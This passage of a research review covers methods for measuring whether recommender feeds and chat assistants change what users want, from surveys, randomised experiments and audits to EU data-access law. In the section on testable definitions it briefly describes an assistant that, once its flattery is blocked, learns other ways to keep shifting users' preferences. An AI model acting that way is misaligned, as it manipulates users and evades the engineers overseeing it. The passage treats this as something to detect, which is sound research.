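The most direct measure is a choice from a fixed menu that the platform does not control. Researchers could show users of the old and new feeds the same videos, with the same descriptions and in random order. In the logit example, the woman would pick the political video 50% of the time if her taste had changed and 33% of the time if only the video's visibility had changed. The menu should leave out any series she is halfway through, because she might pick it to find out the ending rather than because she cares about politics. The researchers should also ask what she expects of each video, because the new feed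 may have changed her beliefs about the videos' quality.

Choices are more informative when people get what they choose. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) warn in *Does choice change preferences?* that choices between vaguely described, hypothetical options, such as holiday destinations known only by name, can be noisy and easily swayed by irrelevant details. A study of political interest could instead offer people a real subscription to either a political magazine or a gardening magazine. Real stakes are harder to arrange for many of the most important preferences, such as what kind of society someone wants to live in.

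A conjoint task breaks preferences into parts by asking people to choose between options whose features vary at random, such as a short political video from a newspaper and a long gardening video from an amateur. Researchers then estimate a weight for each feature, which measures how much it affects the choice. These weights can also distinguish a changed taste from less consistent choosing. Suppose a man's weight for politics over gardening is 0.8 and his weight for short over long videos is 0.4. If both later halve, to 0.4 and 0.2, his choices may just have become less consistent. If they become 1.2 and 0.4, politics matters more to him relative to length than it did before.

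Repeated ratings are cheaper and can cover things that can't be offered as prizes. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) asked 160 people to rate 52 everyday preferences in seven surveys over 13 weeks. Participants also described an experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. For 17.5% of the experiences that had taken place or were under way, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

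This figure would be 69.6% with a threshold of one point and 6.6% with a threshold of four. People give slightly different answers on different days, so some ratings would have changed without any event. The main estimate leaves out postponed or cancelled events, which could have been a useful comparison. The participants were unusual, since about 87% reported working in data annotation or AI training.

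Ratings can even suggest a change where there was none. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) discusses a flaw in experiments where people rate items, choose between them, and then rate them again. Suppose a woman gives two songs 5 out of 7 but has always slightly preferred one of them. She will tend to choose that song and may rate it higher the second time, as if choosing it had made her like it more. A feed study would have the same flaw if it compared ratings of the videos people clicked on with ratings of those they skipped. Researchers could avoid it by randomly assigning people to different feeds and comparing the groups.

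The remaining method is to infer preferences from platform logs, as Netflix did and as Carroll and colleagues did with simulated users in 2022. This covers many people without asking them anything, but the result depends on the assumed choice rule and on what the platform showed. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) tested this by showing the same 25 items alongside either very popular or very unpopular ones. It found that uneven exposure or competition can change the preferences a model infers. So if a new feed changed only what appeared next to political videos, users' interest in politics could appear to have changed.

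### Does asking change the answer?

Measuring a preference can also help form it. As Kanwal and Tran note, people may express different preferences when asked to choose, rate or price the same options, and they judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate. Researchers who change the wording between surveys may therefore record a shift that the new wording caused.

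Choosing can itself change preferences. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 experiments, with 2,191 participants, that corrected the flaw in the rate-choose-rate design. Choosing still changed later preferences by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49).

Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no such effect in a large experiment with real money. They first offered people a lottery alongside one that was obviously better or obviously worse, so the choice revealed nothing about taste. They then offered the original lottery alongside a new one, where neither was obviously better. People picked the original about equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it. Both results could be right, because the experiments Enisman and colleagues reviewed generally involved choices with trade-offs,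 which people may resolve by adjusting what they like. If so, hard choices between appealing options are the most likely to change the preferences a survey is trying to measure.

Asking people whether they intend or expect to do something can also make them more likely to do it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average increase in the behaviour of 0.24 standard deviations. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, a review of health studies, found smaller effects of 0.14 for students and 0.05 for other people.

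When both groups in a randomised study answer the same questions, these effects largely cancel out unless the questions affect the groups differently. For instance, a survey about politics might make users of the new feed notice how political it is. Researchers can check for this by giving some people in each group only the final survey.

### What persists after the system is gone

If a new feed changed someone's preferences, the effect should often outlast the feed. Researchers can therefore withdraw it and see whether people return to their old behaviour. An immediate return suggests that the options or their placement caused the change in behaviour, but a lasting change is harder to interpret.

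*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a study of about 2,000 American adults that included three weeks of payments for using social media less. Participants continued to use it less after the payments ended. The researchers interpret this as habit formation, which The Hamilton Project, which published the work, defines as current use increasing future use. This result could occur without people changing their minds about how much social media they want. In another part of the experiment, people who could set their own screen-time limits also cut their use substantially, which suggests that many had been using social media more than they wanted to.

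The table shows what each explanation would usually predict once the old feed returns.

| Explanation | Behaviour on the platform | Choices from a fixed menu elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Different options | Returns to normal, unless the user has followed new accounts | Unchanged |
| Greater visibility | Returns to normal | Unchanged |
| New information | Stays changed | Changed, unless everyone gets the same information |
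| Habit | Stays changed for a while | Mostly unchanged if the menu removes the usual cues |
| The system has adapted | Stays changed until the system learns otherwise | Unchanged |
| Changed preference | Stays changed | Changed |

A stronger test would combine withdrawal with a fixed menu. Researchers would need the platform's cooperation to randomly assign the feeds, later return everyone to the same feed, and clear what the software had learned during the study. Some weeks later, they would give everyone the same menu and the same facts about each option. If the groups still chose differently, a changed preference would be the most likely explanation.

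If they chose alike, the feed might still have changed their preferences temporarily. A man might care intensely about a political cause during a month when his feed is full of it, donate his savings, and then lose interest. Researchers would miss the change unless they also measured his preferences during that month.

### Why conversation logs are not enough

People rarely say that a preference has changed, even in chat logs, which seem more promising than clicks because people explain themselves in words. Li and colleagues give the example of a woman who likes to explore ideas through questions, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. Her conversations would be consistent with a change on the day of her promotion, a gradual change over the following months, or no change at all.

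Real logs don't contain users' actual preferences, so Li and colleagues built HorizonBench from simulated users. They first decided what each of 360 users would prefer and when this would change, then had language models write six months of conversations to match. For each of the benchmark's 4,245 questions, a model must pick which of five replies suits the user's current preferences.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models tested on the whole benchmark, got 52.8% right, where guessing would get 20%. The researchers made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations. When a preference had changed, models' wrong answers matched the old preference more often than chance would predict. An auditor who used such a model to search logs for preference shifts would therefore probably miss some.

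On a sample of 200 questions, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 27% and 58% when given only the relevant conversations, slightly below their scores with the full history. Finding those conversations was therefore not the main difficulty. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the models' scores by 22 and 11 points.

Human readers did better on a related task. Given the old preference and the conversation about the life event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. But they were identifying what a plausible character would want. A real chief executive might still enjoy exploring ideas through questions, and in the survey data most events did not produce large changes in several ratings.

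Logs are even less informative about whether the assistant caused a change. Suppose the woman's assistant starts giving her short lists of instructions, and after a few weeks she stops asking for anything else. She may have come to prefer lists or given up asking for a discussion.

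## Which definitions can be tested on a deployed system?

Logs from one system record what people did with it, but not what they would have done with a different one. To find that out, researchers have to vary the system, which few people outside the company that runs it can do freely. The table lists what a test of each definition would need. "Platform" here includes companies that run chat assistants.

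| Definition | Quantity to estimate | Data and access | Assumptions | Who could run the test | Best current approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Difference in preferences between the system and a named baseline | Random assignment, and preferences measured outside the system | The groups don't affect each other, and similar people drop out of each | Platform, regulator or outside researcher | A randomised experiment ending in a fixed menu of choices |
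| Incentive | Reward the system would gain in training by changing the preference | Training rewards, retraining schedule and user data | The causal diagram is right, and people's responses to different actions are related in a known way | Platform, or a regulator with access to training records | A diagram drawn from company documents, plus simulated users |
| Intent | Change in behaviour once the preference shift no longer pays | Control over training or over what the system is told | Only the payoff changes, and the system registers the change | Platform; outside researchers for chat assistants | Prompts that make the result worthless or certain |
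| Endorsement | Share of people who accept the change beforehand, afterwards and without exposure | Surveys of users and of an unexposed group | People answer sincerely and understand the change | Anyone who can recruit people before they use the system | Questions about meta-preferences within a randomised experiment |
| Autonomy | Part of the change that depends on bypassing judgement | The system's messages, and people's reactions to sound and faulty reasons | Researchers agree on which reasons are good | Outside researchers for chat assistants; mainly platforms for feeds | Disclosure experiments and counts of manipulative tactics |

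Outside researchers can most easily test the counterfactual and endorsement definitions, because both depend on measurements of users, and researchers can recruit users without the company's help. Testing for an incentive requires details of how the system was trained. Even the company could not settle every case, because experiments cannot isolate effects that work through preferences over several steps.

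An outsider can test a chat assistant's intent by telling it that a commission no longer applies and seeing whether its behavior changes. The same test doesn't work on a feed, because an outsider can't tell it that clicks no longer count. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts to keep its influence. For example, if engineers blocked an assistant's flattery and it learned to produce the same change in users by other means, that would be evidence of intent. Only someone who can retrain the assistant could run this test.

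Platforms could run almost all of these tests, but they have little reason to publish unfavorable results. Carroll and colleagues note that monitoring a live recommender's effects usually requires the owner's permission, and owners rarely give it because the findings could damage their reputation.

### Five ways to vary the system

Platforms run A/B tests, such as the Netflix experiment, in which they randomly divide users between two versions of a system. Because both groups stay on the platform, an A/B test measures the effect of changing the feed, not the effect of using the platform at all. These tests usually record only behaviour, so a company looking for preference shifts would have to add a survey or a fixed menu of choices.

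Outside researchers can instead pay randomly chosen people to switch feeds or to stop using a platform for some weeks. Switching compares two feeds, while stopping compares the platform with whatever people do instead. Not everyone complies. Suppose 60% of the people offered money switch to a chronological feed, 10% of the others switch anyway, and the people offered money end up 0.2 points less interested in politics on average than the others. If the offer affects interest only by getting people to switch, then switching lowered interest by an average of 0.2 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.4 points among those who switched because of the offer. This estimate leaves out anyone who would not switch for the money, and they may be the heaviest users.

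In the European Union, such a study can use an existing feed as its baseline, because the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to offer one that does not rely on profiling the user. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), issued by the EU's data protection authorities, a platform should not continue to profile people while they have this option switched on. The software should then learn nothing new about their tastes, which rules out one other explanation for a lasting change in behaviour.

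A browser tool changes a page after the platform has sent it but before the user sees it. Researchers can use one without the platform's permission to compare the platform's order with another order of the same posts. A tool that only reorders or hides posts cannot test what would happen if the platform chose different ones, and it doesn't affect the platform's phone app.

Researchers can use automated test accounts to compare how a system treats users who behave differently. They might program one account to watch political videos to the end and another to skip them, then compare the two feeds after a week. The accounts have no preferences to shift, so the comparison can only show what the system recommends to people who behave in those ways. To conclude anything about preferences, researchers would need separate evidence of how people respond to such feeds.

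For chat assistants, researchers can randomly assign people to versions that differ in one trait, such as how much they flatter the user. They can train the trait into a model or ask for it in the prompt. This compares more flattery with less, so measuring the assistant's whole effect also requires a group that uses no assistant. An instruction to flatter may also make replies longer or less accurate, and researchers should check for this. Even then, the result applies to the version they made, which may flatter more than any product in use.

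### When individual effects cancel out

All the designs that involve people compare group averages, which can hide large effects on individuals. For example, if a feed makes five people much more interested in politics and five others less interested by the same amount, the average doesn't change.

| People | Rating without the feed | Rating with the feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five who would otherwise have little interest | 4 | 6 | +2 |
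| Five who would otherwise have more interest | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Average of all ten | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The feed has moved everyone by two points, but its average effect is zero. A randomised experiment on a large population of such people would find no difference between its groups, even in the spread of ratings, because half the people in each group would be at 4 and half at 6.

Researchers can detect this pattern if they know beforehand who is likely to move in which direction. If people's ratings at the start were already 4 and 6, researchers could look separately at those who started at 4, who would end at 6 with the feed and stay at 4 without it. If all ten instead started at 5 and would have drifted to 4 or 6 without the feed, the starting ratings would not help, and researchers would need to have measured some other trait that predicts the direction, such as age or political party.

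### When both groups share one learning system

An experiment also relies on the assumption that treating one person does not affect another. Recommenders break this assumption because they learn from all users. Suppose average interest in politics would be 4 if all users had the old feed and 6 if all had the new one. A company gives the new feed to half of its users, who start watching more political videos. The shared model learns that these videos are popular and shows more of them to people on the old feed too, whose interest rises to 4.5. The measured effect is then 1.5 instead of 2.

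Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the error as

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*,

where ρ is the share of users who get the new version, τ_exp is the effect the experiment finds, and τ* is the effect of giving the new version to everyone. In the example, the bias is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The two researchers, who work at the games platform Roblox, expect the error usually to favour the existing version, because most of the training data comes from it and because creators have adapted their content to it.

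Zheng and Zhao describe a redesign of the small images that advertise content in a feed. The company launched it in two phases. An A/B test before each launch found no significant effect on the main metrics, but the metrics rose after each launch. They suggest that creators had made new images to suit the format, and that content which did well in it then got more exposure. Changes to ranking formulas also had larger effects after launch than in tests. The paper gives no figures for these gaps, so it is evidence that the problem occurs but not of its size.

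One remedy is to train each version only on data from its own group, which Zheng and Zhao consider fairer but possibly too expensive at scale. Another is to increase ρ in stages and see whether the measured effect grows. An outside researcher can do neither. If a few thousand people on a platform with millions of users switch to a chronological feed, they will barely affect what the shared model learns, but the study will miss effects that would appear only if everyone switched, such as news sites writing different headlines.

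A stricter remedy divides the content as well as the users, so each group sees only posts from creators assigned to it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect of this on a large content platform. They ran the same recommendation policy in every group, so any difference had to come from the design. With 10% of viewers in each group, cutting the available creators from 70% to 10% reduced the time people spent on new content from unfamiliar accounts by 12.3%. With 2% of viewers and 2% of creators in a group, the reduction was 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

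Shen and colleagues attribute much of the loss to poorer matches, since a recommender with fewer posts to choose from is less likely to find one that suits a particular viewer. A feed with less appealing content may also have less power to change what people want, so isolation could make a feed look less influential than it normally is. Dividing the content also doesn't prevent contamination through a shared model unless the company separates the training data too.

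### How many people a small shift requires

Effects on preferences may be small, and small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the shift in standard deviations. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size d.

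Detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 6,300 people per group (n = 15.7 ÷ 0.05²), or 12,600 in all. Detecting a shift of 0.5 requires 63 per group. A shift of 0.05 would move a typical person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile of political interest, which hardly matters for one person but could matter across an electorate.

If only half of the people assigned to a new feed use it, the average shift falls to 0.025 and the study needs four times as many people, about 25,000 per group. Measuring preferences beforehand can reduce the required sample. If people's ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ratings reduces it to 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the original, about 3,200 per group. Looking for opposite shifts in two halves of the population increases the required sample, because each half needs a full sample.

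An experiment with 488 people, the size of the disclosure study by Smith and colleagues, can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.25 standard deviations or more. If a study of that size finds no significant effect, there could still be a shift of 0.05 standard deviations. Platforms can easily collect clicks from enough users to detect smaller shifts, but to measure what users value, they would have to persuade thousands of them to answer questions.

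### Auditing the feed instead of the user

An auditor can avoid these problems by examining only the feed. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed an audit for rules of the form "the feed should be similar for these two users". For example, a regulator might require left-wing and right-wing users to get similar medical advice about COVID-19. The auditor submits made-up user profiles to the platform's software and compares the resulting feeds, without seeing the code or any real person's data.

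*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) adapted the audit to compare a platform's filtered feed with a baseline feed for the same profile, such as a chronological feed or a random selection of posts from accounts the user follows. The auditor uses the posts in each feed to estimate a few numbers (θ) that describe it, and fails the platform if the two sets of estimates are too far apart.

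Suppose θ is just the share of posts that are political. If the auditor collects m posts from each feed, the platform fails when

(θ̂_filtered − θ̂_baseline)² × I > (2/m) × 3.84.

The Fisher information, I, measures how precisely a post reveals θ and here equals 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. The auditor calculates it from each feed's estimate of θ and uses the larger result. The value 3.84 sets the risk of wrongly failing a platform at 5% when the auditor tests one profile.

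| Posts from each feed | Political share, baseline | Political share, filtered | Left side | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 30% | 0.063 | 0.154 | Pass |
| 50 | 20% | 40% | 0.250 | 0.154 | Fail |
| 500 | 20% | 30% | 0.063 | 0.015 | Fail |

A pass therefore means only that the auditor found no clear difference in the posts collected. A feed with 1.5 times as many political posts as the baseline passes if the auditor collects 50 posts but fails if the auditor collects 500.

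The audit is supposed to protect users' decisions without observing them. Cen and Shah model a user who learns from the posts and then decides something, such as whether to get vaccinated. They show that, under certain conditions, content most influences a user who takes every post at face value, whom they call the "most gullible user". If this user would learn nearly the same thing from both feeds, other users should also make nearly the same decisions whichever feed they see. The guarantee is approximate, applies to long feeds, and assumes that posts are drawn independently from a type of distribution the auditor has chosen.

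A pass is indirect evidence against influence relative to that baseline. Individual effects don't cancel out, because the auditor checks each profile separately. A fail shows that the feeds differ, but not that anyone's preferences changed, since people may ignore the extra political posts. The model also doesn't separate preferences from beliefs, because a change in either could lead to a different decision.

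Three features of the audit limit its use for detecting preference shifts. First, it compares single feeds, so a difference too small to detect on any one day could still change someone over a year. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) extends the comparison over time, which would help. Second, the choice of θ matters, since an auditor who only counts political posts will miss a change in how angry those posts are. Third, Cen and Shah show that more varied feeds pass more easily. They welcome this because it gives platforms a reason to offer diverse content, but it also lets two feeds with different average political slants pass if each contains a wide enough mix.

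### Measuring a company's power over its users

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a company could change the people who use its system. They intended it mainly for competition law, where regulators struggle to define the market a platform belongs to. Let z(u) be some fact about person u under the current system, and z_f(u) the same fact if the company took a different action, f. Performative power is

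P = sup_f (1/N) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where N is the number of people, dist is a measure of distance, and sup_f means the largest value that any of the company's possible actions could produce, or approach.

The fact represented by z can be a click, an hour of viewing or a preference. In the ten-person example, P is 2 if z is interest in politics and the only other action is to remove the feed. The individual effects don't cancel out in P because distances are never negative. An experiment would measure only the average effect, which is zero. In general, the size of any one action's average effect is a lower bound for P, because individual effects may cancel out in the average and another action might have a larger effect.

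Hardt and colleagues used this to reinterpret an earlier study of search advertising. In that study, an advertisement got 0.0048 more clicks per view (21% more) in the top position than in the second. If the advertisements one person sees don't affect what others click on, the search engine's performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that when a company wants accurate predictions, lower performative power reduces the most it can gain by steering people instead of just learning from existing data. But experiments give only lower bounds, so they can show that a company has performative power but not that it lacks it.

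In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied the measure to real searches on Google and Bing. Their browser extension randomly rearranged the results each time a participant searched. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people supplied 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google. When the extension swapped the top two results, the share of clicks on the result that Google had ranked first fell from 43% to 24%. Moving that result down two places reduced its clicks by more than half.

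This is strong evidence that the order of results affects choices, at least for these participants, whom the researchers recruited through personal contacts. It is not evidence of changed preferences, because position also affects what people notice and trust.

Because each search gets its own random arrangement, the researchers have to assume that a rearranged page doesn't affect what the same person clicks on later. A lasting change in what someone wants would violate that assumption. To study preferences, they would have to keep each person on one arrangement for months and then measure what that person values outside the search engine. Each person would then count as one observation instead of hundreds, and with 85 people the researchers could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

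Hardt and colleagues distinguish power from harm and suggest treating a high value of P as a reason to investigate. A platform that could change users' preferences may never have done so, and P doesn't measure whether users would mind the change.

### What data researchers can obtain

Some of these tests need records that only platforms hold, and platforms have made those records harder to get. X ended free data access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

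Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes:

- Public data, such as posts anyone can see, is available to researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. They apply directly to the platform, and non-profit organisations qualify.
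- Non-public data is available only to "vetted" researchers, who must also belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, which normally has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or explain why it will not.

Under either route, the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. The list of these risks does not name preference manipulation, but a study could qualify by examining effects on elections, consumer protection, children or mental well-being. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough. It seldom would be for preference research, because public posts do not show what the feed selected for a particular person.

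Researchers have been able to apply for access to non-public data since 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission has also fined X for breaking the DSA's rules on public data for research, in its first such decision against a platform.

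Vetted access could make outside experiments much more informative. Researchers may combine platform data with data from other sources, so they could randomly assign volunteers to feeds, measure their preferences in surveys, and ask the platform what it showed each of them. But Article 40 only gives researchers access to data. It doesn't let them make a platform run a new experiment or retrain a model, which a test of intent in a feed would require.

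Access to conversations with language models is more limited. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and the additional duties that come with this designation apply from the end of December 2026 (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). According to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT was classed as a search engine because it now includes search functions and the law has no category for AI platforms. OpenAI could therefore argue that conversations without a web search fall outside Article 40. Conversations are also more private than most platform data, so researchers would probably have to analyse them inside a secure system without taking copies.

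For now, outside researchers mostly depend on conversations that users volunteer. WildChat, for example, is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. People who know that researchers will read their conversations may withhold the most personal ones, and those may be the ones in which an assistant most influences what they want.

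## Do recommender systems shift what people want?

Because platforms share little data, researchers have mostly tested feeds by building their own, altering existing ones with browser tools, or paying people to change their settings. These experiments show that changing the feed affects what people watch and how long they stay, and sometimes shifts their political attitudes slightly. Researchers have measured tastes much less often, and none of the main experiments distinguished a change in what people value from a change in what they believe.

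### A displayed rating can change a person's own

Some film and shopping sites show a predicted rating, the score the software expects a particular user to give an item. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this number affects how much people say they like something. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same television episode and rated it from 1 to 5. Before rating it, most saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5, while a control group saw none.

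People's ratings moved towards the predicted rating they had seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The shift grew in proportion to how far the researchers had altered the prediction. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just repeating the last number they had read.

A rating is a stated preference, which makes this one of the few experiments to measure preferences. But a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean someone enjoyed the episode more. A viewer unsure whether to give it a 3 or a 4 may take the prediction as a hint about how to use the scale. Offering people a second episode a week later, with no predicted rating, would show whether their taste had changed.

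The result is mainly relevant to the counterfactual definition, with "no prediction" as the baseline. It is also relevant to the autonomy definition, because the number contained no information about the episode. But it is sensible to give some weight to a prediction from a system that seems reliable, so these viewers were arguably deceived rather than led to stop thinking.

A recommender would not normally learn to inflate ratings like this. The researchers chose the errors, whereas training penalises a rating predictor for its errors, so it should show its best estimate. Most feeds also show no predicted ratings and influence people through the items they display. Software rewarded for sales might learn to exaggerate ratings, but only if it could choose the displayed number.

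Anchoring could distort ratings even when a system displays its actual predictions. If the software predicts a 4 for a viewer who would have given a 3, and seeing the prediction raises the viewer's rating to 3.5, the error looks half as large as it was. The company then retrains the software on the distorted rating. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) later studied whether displaying ratings differently could reduce the bias.

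### Different viewing, similar opinions

The first large test on real platforms took place during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to switch a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feed to a reverse-chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends.

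Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months did not detectably change how far apart people were on political issues, how much they disliked the other party (affective polarisation) or how much they knew about politics. This is evidence against a large influence of the ranked feed relative to a chronological one, but only for people who had already been using the ranked feed. If it had changed them years earlier, three months without it might not have changed them back.

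To control the recommendations people saw, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The site looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos about either gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the four experiments, each person watched a first video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some people were recommended two videos from each side. For others, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched.

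Among liberals, the skewed recommendations raised the share of chosen videos that were liberal by 6 percentage points, and among conservatives they lowered it by 12. Choosing at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the change in options is enough to explain the change in behaviour. The recommendations also increased viewing time by 7.3 minutes among moderates who started with a liberal video in one experiment, and reduced it by 4.9 minutes among those who started with a conservative video in another.

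Opinions hardly moved. The researchers surveyed people roughly a week before the session and again right after it, and placed their views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Only two of the twelve comparisons between skewed and balanced recommendations showed a significant shift in policy views. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

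Both shifts came from the same experiment on the minimum wage, which had the largest sample. They may be chance results, but Liu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran, so a small effect on that issue remains possible. In a fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Both kinds of series had the same effect on their opinions.

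The four experiments had 8,883 participants, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. That is long compared with the median exposure of 101 seconds that Liu and colleagues found when they reviewed a decade of comparable studies in the journal *PNAS*, but very short compared with years of using YouTube. The recommendations also did not draw on anyone's viewing history. The results are good evidence that skewed recommendations do not quickly radicalise most people on these two issues. They are relevant to the counterfactual definition, with balanced recommendations as the baseline.

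### Shifts in political feelings and priorities

Researchers have found clearer effects on X. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser tool to rearrange the feeds of American users in the summer before the 2024 election. A language model checked each political post for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters and support for undemocratic practices. Posts expressing at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

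Participants used their feeds normally for three days, and then the researchers changed some of the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 participants, the tool pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In another, with 529 participants, it added hostile posts that suited the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds did not change.

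Participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with the control group, participants who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, but the results are more convincing together because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that shifts of this size in American society have taken about three years.

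The experiment measured an attitude, which could have changed because a belief changed. Someone who reads fewer posts about the other side's worst members may conclude that most of its members are decent, and so like them more. The effect on emotions seems to have been brief. In short surveys inside the feed, people reported about 5 points less anger out of 100 when the tool hid hostile posts and about 5 points more when it added them, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions.

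This result shows what a different ranking could do, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking X used in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

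Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed became more conservative. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 55th percentile. On the ranked feed, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% on the chronological feed. People on the ranked feed were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change.

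Ranking policy issues by importance comes closer to measuring a preference than anything else in these political experiments, but it doesn't separate values from beliefs. X's feed algorithm showed people 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Someone who came to believe from such posts that crime was rising might rank it higher without caring more about safety. To check this, the researchers could have given everyone the same crime figures and then asked them to rank the issues again.

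### Why switching a feed off may not undo its effects

For people who had already been using X's ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The index changed by 0.02 standard deviations. This part of the experiment had 3,759 people, compared with 1,206 in the part that switched the ranking on, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. If switching the ranking off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have fallen by 0.12, but the reported figures are compatible only with a change between about −0.03 and 0.06.

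Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following afterwards. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The chronological feeds of those who were switched also contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who stayed. Someone who returned to the chronological feed would therefore keep seeing much of what the ranking had introduced.

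This explanation is plausible but not established. Gauthier and colleagues did not control which accounts people followed, and they did not switch the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people. The two parts of the experiment also involved different kinds of people, as those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but the researchers accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could have contributed.

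A follow-up could switch people to the ranked feed for some weeks, return them to the chronological one, and remove the newly followed accounts for a random half. If only that half went back to their earlier views, the accounts had been sustaining the change. If neither half did, the new attitudes were lasting without further exposure, as we would expect of a changed preference or a firmly held belief.

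Because of this asymmetry, a rule requiring platforms to offer a chronological feed may do little for people who have used a ranked one for years. The default feed for new users could matter more, but none of the experiments here studied them.

### Do people want what the ranking selects?

Endorsement definitions require researchers to ask people what they think of a change. The closest evidence comes from studies that asked people what they think of their feeds. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts the ranked feed would have shown each person and the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like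 it.

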